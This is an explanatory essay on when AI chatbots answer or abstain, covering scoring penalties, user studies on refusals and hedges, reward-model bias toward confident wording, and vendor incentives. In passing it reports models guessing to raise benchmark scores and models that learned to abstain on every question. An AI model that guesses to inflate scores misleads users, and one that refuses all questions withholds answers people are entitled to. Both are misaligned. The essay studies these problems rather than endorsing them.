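Answering one more question adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, if the answer is correct, 2 to its numerator. This raises the score on average when the probability of being correct is greater than half the current F-score. OpenAI's o1-preview had an F-score of 44.8% in 2024, so it could gain by guessing whenever it was more than about 22% sure. Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, needed to be only about 4% sure. The F-score thus gives the weakest models the most incentive to guess. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues recognized that the F-score could reward guessing and suggested a fixed penalty instead,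 though they called the choice of penalty size "somewhat arbitrary".

Stating the penalty in the question avoids a hidden threshold, but users rarely do this, so someone else usually has to choose the threshold. The model's developer could set a general default, and a company that builds a legal or medical service on the model could set a stricter one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) already takes this approach to other behavior, with defaults that users or developers can override.

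A default threshold for a whole field won't suit every question in it. A medical service might receive one question about a safe dose and another about who discovered penicillin. A 95% threshold makes sense for the dose question but would needlessly withhold many answers to questions like the one about penicillin.

The model could instead judge the stakes from the question. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with hidden penalties suited to each context could measure this ability, though they warn that different harms are hard to compare. A test might ask for the same conversion from ounces to grams in a recipe and in a prescription, with a larger hidden penalty for the prescription, and check whether the model takes more care there. But many models respond poorly even to a penalty stated as a number, and a model that has to estimate the penalty could also get the estimate wrong.

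If a model could state its confidence reliably, it often wouldn't have to choose between risking a wrong answer and giving none. Suppose it is 70% sure of an answer. If a user thinks an error is as bad as a right answer is good, the answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If another user thinks an error is nine times as bad, it is worth 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points. A default threshold of 75% would withhold the answer from both users, and a threshold of 50% would give it to both. If the model says it is about 70% sure, the first user can rely on the answer and the second can check it. Because hedging words are so unstable, a calibrated number would probably serve both users better than "probably". When a program acts on the answer without a person reading it, the program's developer has to choose the threshold in advance.

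## Do users and vendors want confident answers?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in a September 2025 essay that a cautious chatbot would lose customers, predicting that users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to 30% of queries. He also argued that estimating uncertainty takes too much computation for a consumer service, though he accepted that the expense could be worthwhile in fields such as medicine and finance, where mistakes do more harm.

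Tangermann reported the argument for the news site Futurism in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*. The headline is too strong, because Xing made a prediction but didn't test it. Other researchers have since tested parts of the prediction.

### Would a chatbot abstain on 30% of queries?

Xing bases the 30% on the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, but it isn't one of their results. Their closest figure comes from an example in which a base model gets at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That is an error rate for one kind of fact, before the later training in which a model can learn to abstain, so it doesn't predict how many ordinary queries a finished chatbot would decline.

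Models do abstain more than 30% of the time on some hard tests. GPT-5-mini, for example, abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions. If it abstained at the same rate on equally hard questions in ordinary use and answered everything else, those hard questions would have to make up about 47% of all queries for its overall abstention rate to reach 30%. Many queries, such as requests to shorten an email, don't call for a factual answer that a model could withhold. A model could also reach 30% by declining questions it can answer, but a score that penalizes errors gives it no points for doing so.

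Xing's evidence that users would leave is an anecdote from an air-quality project he worked on. He reports that people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with displays that looked confident, even when the confident readings turned out to be inaccurate. An air-quality display differs from a chatbot, though, because chatbot users can ask a follow-up question when the model abstains.

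### How much do people dislike refusals?

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how people feel about refusals. The researchers showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers that two language models had written in advance. One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. For other groups, the researchers replaced two or four of the answers (11% or 22%) with refusals. Some of these groups also saw a brief reason for each refusal, such as conflicting information.

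Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and they liked even wrong answers much better than refusals. The reported averages and differences imply scores of about 3.8 for a right answer, 3.0 for a wrong one and 1.4 for a refusal.

The raters did not necessarily know they were preferring falsehoods, since nobody told them during the rating which answers were wrong. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, they rated wrong answers only about 0.8 points below right ones, so many of the wrong answers must have seemed fairly believable. Someone who later acted on a wrong answer and discovered the error might have rated it differently.

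The satisfaction scores are still a problem for a company that relies on immediate ratings. Suppose a chatbot gives nine right answers and nine wrong ones, and an improved version replaces four of the wrong answers with refusals. Errors fall from nine to five, but at the scores above, average satisfaction also falls, from 3.4 to about 3.0. Better judgment about when to abstain can't solve this, because users rate even a correct refusal lower than the error it replaces.

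With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, the increase was small, from 1.24 to 1.41, and could have been due to chance. Explanations seem to make occasional refusals more acceptable but help little when refusals are frequent.

After the session, however, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. The average rating didn't differ significantly between the groups, even when 22% of the replies were refusals. But people with a strong desire for definite answers rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher than the other systems. These people were also somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a company that catered to their preference would expose them to more errors that they might not notice.

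Participants didn't regard the refusing systems' remaining answers as more accurate, and they were right. The design removed equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. The experiment therefore measured reactions to refusals that didn't improve reliability. A system that mostly withheld its errors might earn more trust over time, but only if users could find out that its answers had become more reliable.

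### Do they stop using the system?

People who say they intend to use a system may not come back to it. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment spent about 17 minutes on questions they hadn't chosen, and the highest refusal rate was below Xing's 30%. Xing predicted what people would do with their own questions when they could switch to another chatbot.

One system in real use abstained more often than that. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that answers questions about development policy from World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, it says "I don't know," explains why and suggests another way to ask. At first it had about 50 reports and abstained on 40% to 70% of queries. After the World Bank team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports in July 2025, abstentions fell below 10%.

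Over the whole study, from May to August 2025, 26.6% of users returned for more than one session, which the researchers consider comparable to or better than typical rates for productivity apps. The return rate is weak evidence about abstention because it combines users who got many refusals with users who got few. Comparing return rates before and after the expansion would be more informative, although the larger library also made the assistant more useful in other ways.

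Both reactions came up in interviews with 20 users. Most welcomed the abstentions, and one called "I don't know" "half of the answer", because it showed where the evidence ran out. Another found the phrase rude. A third said that if the assistant kept saying it, "I'm just going to go and use Google", as Xing predicts. In a survey of 118 users at the end, 89% said they would recommend the assistant, but people who had given up on it were probably less likely to respond. Policy researchers also have more reason than most people to value an assistant that doesn't invent sources.

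Evidence from general-purpose chatbots is thinner. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that students were much less likely to stop using ChatGPT if it had told them about its limitations and they had changed their prompts in response. At any given time, these students had an estimated 3% of the others' risk of stopping (a hazard ratio of 0.03). A message about limitations probably didn't cause an effect that large. Determined students are more likely to rephrase a question and to keep using the tool, and students who stay longer have more chances to see such a message.

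None of these studies randomly assigned people to a cautious or a confident chatbot and followed them for months. So Xing could be right that a chatbot that often abstains would lose users to rivals that always answer. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that occasional abstentions would drive users away.

### Do people make better decisions?

Users can dislike a warning and still benefit from it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they wanted. Most also saw an AI search system's answers, which the researchers had chosen so that exactly half were right. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems").

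| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Right when the AI was wrong | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | 64.7% | – |

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system but raised the accuracy of their final answers by about 9 percentage points. A company that judged hedges by whether people wanted to use the product would reject first-person ones, even though they helped its users. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce willingness to use the system, but their smaller gain in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

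The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. They probably made people check more. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers. But random hedges also led people away from right answers. In the impersonal group, when the AI was right, participants' accuracy was 94.8% without a hedge and 83.1% with one. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should lead fewer people away from right ones.

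The AI in this study was wrong half the time, which limits how far the result applies. People without the AI (last row of the table) did about as well as those who saw first-person hedges, so the hedges mostly undid harm that the AI had caused. A more accurate AI would cause less harm, and needless hedges would more often lead people away from a right answer.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether hedges help when they match the model's confidence. Across their experiments, 301 people judged how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be right. When people saw the models' usual explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they assigned the right answer a higher probability about 59% to 60% of the time, while the models'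 internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the answers apart.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They analyzed the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably, but the participants' own answers to multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

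The likely reason is that they had no good alternative. The questions required specialist knowledge, and participants could rely only on their own knowledge and the AI's reply. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answer they rejected was right 39% of the time. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the internet, so a warning gave them a reason to check the AI's answer. An honest "I'm not sure" is therefore worth more to a user who can check the answer or ask someone else.

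### Raters teach models what they like

User preferences also affect how developers train models. In preference training, raters compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which reply they would choose. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike replies that express doubt, the chatbot will learn to avoid giving them.

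*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that human raters were biased against hedged answers but not in favor of emphatic certainty. The scores of reward models matched the raters' dislike of hedging. A model can therefore please raters with a plain guess, without claiming to be certain. The study also found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I would answer it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's".

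Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models by attaching different confidence scores to the same reply. The reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score, whether the reply was labeled good or bad in the test set. Only the score differed, so the preference can't have come from better content.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) also finds this bias. It assumes that an unbiased reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and finally a plain wrong one. All the reward models tested scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer contained a hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

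A small calculation shows how this bias can weaken an error penalty. Suppose a developer adds the two rewards together, and the reward model scores any definite answer b points higher than an abstention, right or wrong. With the usual penalty L for an error, answering then pays if

p − L(1 − p) + b > 0,

which means

p > (L − b)/(1 + L).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 3, a reward of b = 0.5 for giving any answer lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 62.5%. With L = 1, the same reward lowers it from 50% to 25%. If b is as large as L, the model never gains by abstaining. To keep the 75% threshold when b = 0.5, the developer would have to raise the penalty from 3 to 5. A penalty that works in an experiment without the reward for answering may therefore be too weak for a commercial chatbot.

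Developers can also correct the reward model. The method in *One Bias After Another* significantly reduced the bias toward confident wording in every model tested. The corrected models preferred plain answers when they could already pick out the right one and hedged answers when they could not, which is close to what an error penalty is meant to teach. The preference for confident wording is a strong default in current training methods, but developers can reduce it.

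### What does it cost to check an answer?

Xing's objection about computing costs applies to only some ways of estimating uncertainty. The two-answer check takes about three calls to the model, two for the answers and one for the comparison. A model that has learned to abstain during training needs only one call. Training with a penalty needn't take more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning, since it changes only how the grader scores the replies.

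A company that does use the check needs more extra calls to avoid each error when the model is wrong less often. On SimpleQA, the check removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers per hundred questions using 200 extra calls, or about 7 calls for each error avoided. If the model were wrong on only 2% of ordinary questions and the check removed the same two-thirds of its errors, avoiding each error would take about 150 extra calls. This supports Xing's point that checking every reply in a mass-market chatbot would be wasteful.

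The company doesn't have to check every reply, though. If it checks a share f of queries, the average number of calls is 1 + 2f. Checking the riskiest 10% would raise the average from 1 to 1.2, an increase of 20% instead of 200%. The company would first need a low-compute way to recognize risky queries, such as looking at the probabilities the model assigns to its own words.

A check also makes users wait. The model can produce the two answers at the same time, but it has to finish both before they can be compared, and the company can't start showing the reply until the check is complete. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examines the effect of delays in 324,029 conversations on a website where visitors compare chatbots. About 23% of visitors asked a second question, and that share was roughly 2 percentage points lower when the first answer took about 2.7 times as long. Harder questions are less likely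 to explain the result, because the estimate was similar when the researchers based it only on the delays other visitors had with the same models on the same day.

Slower answers had no clear effect on whether people returned within a week. These results don't suggest that a modest delay drives users away, though visitors to a comparison site may be more patient than people with urgent questions.

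### Who pays for an error?

A vendor's willingness to reduce errors depends on how much those errors hurt the vendor. Suppose a correct answer gains the user and the vendor 1 point each, and declining to answer gains them nothing. An error loses the user 3 points but the vendor only 1, because the user often doesn't notice the error or doesn't blame the product. The user would want the chatbot to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, while the vendor does best with a threshold of 50%.

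Leaderboards can widen this gap. IBM engineer Chris Hay said on the company's podcast that external benchmarks push providers to maximize accuracy even if hallucinations increase, according to IBM Think, the company's online magazine. If the main leaderboards penalized errors instead, the errors they measure would lower a vendor's ranking, even if its own users would never notice them. Whether a lower ranking would hurt a vendor more than a loss of users depends on how many customers choose a chatbot by its benchmark scores.

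Legal liability, like a penalty, discourages confident errors, but so far much of it has fallen on people and companies that use AI systems. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting invented court decisions that ChatGPT had supplied. Other courts have since penalized lawyers for similar filings. These sanctions give lawyers a reason to demand more reliable tools, but the chatbot's developer pays nothing.

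*New sources of inaccuracy* lists Air Canada's chatbot among the systems whose false statements have done harm. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot on its website had misinformed about bereavement fares. The conversation took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The case is still a warning to businesses that use chatbots to answer customers.

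In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over a false accusation that ChatGPT had made against a radio host, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. If a general warning gives a developer that much protection, liability provides less reason to make the model abstain.

Business customers may have more influence, because they suffer the consequences of errors and can choose another supplier. The World Bank, for example, accepts frequent abstentions from its assistant to protect the credibility of its answers. The same reasoning supports Xing's own exception for medicine and finance. His objection is strongest for free consumer chatbots, whose users often can't tell that an answer is wrong and can easily switch to a competitor.

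### What have developers done?

Major developers already accept the principle that an error is worse than an abstention. OpenAI wrote it into its Model Spec, and Anthropic applied it in the net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. These steps are modest because the Model Spec doesn't specify how large the penalty should be, and a score in a system card doesn't show that Anthropic used it as a training reward.

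Artificial Analysis has gone further by counting AA-Omniscience in its general ranking of models, where customers and developers are likely to see it. The test uses the penalized score that Kalai and colleagues propose but not the stated threshold, because the prompt doesn't give the size of the penalty.

Vendors have responded to these incentives in different ways. On AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a definite right or wrong answer to about 94% of the questions, even though OpenAI had published the case for abstaining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the newer version of the test and gave a definite answer to only about 63%. Google was therefore willing to build a model that abstains on more than 30% of hard questions, though it could abstain much less often in ordinary use.

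Some people who want better evaluations also worry about overcorrection. Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, told IBM Think's podcast that the industry is now at one end of a spectrum, where accuracy comes before everything else. A model at the other end, which says "I don't know" to every question, "is not very useful either". She called for rewards and evaluations that help developers choose a point between the two. Some models in the training experiments did learn to abstain on everything. Her warning supports using moderate penalties and reporting coverage alongside the score, both of which are compatible with what Kalai and colleagues propose.

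Vempala told IBM Think that developers could change pretraining to penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. But he warned that researchers don't fully understand why the present method works so well, and that the change might make models worse at writing whole documents. The successful experiments with penalties avoided this risk by changing only the rewards used after pretraining.
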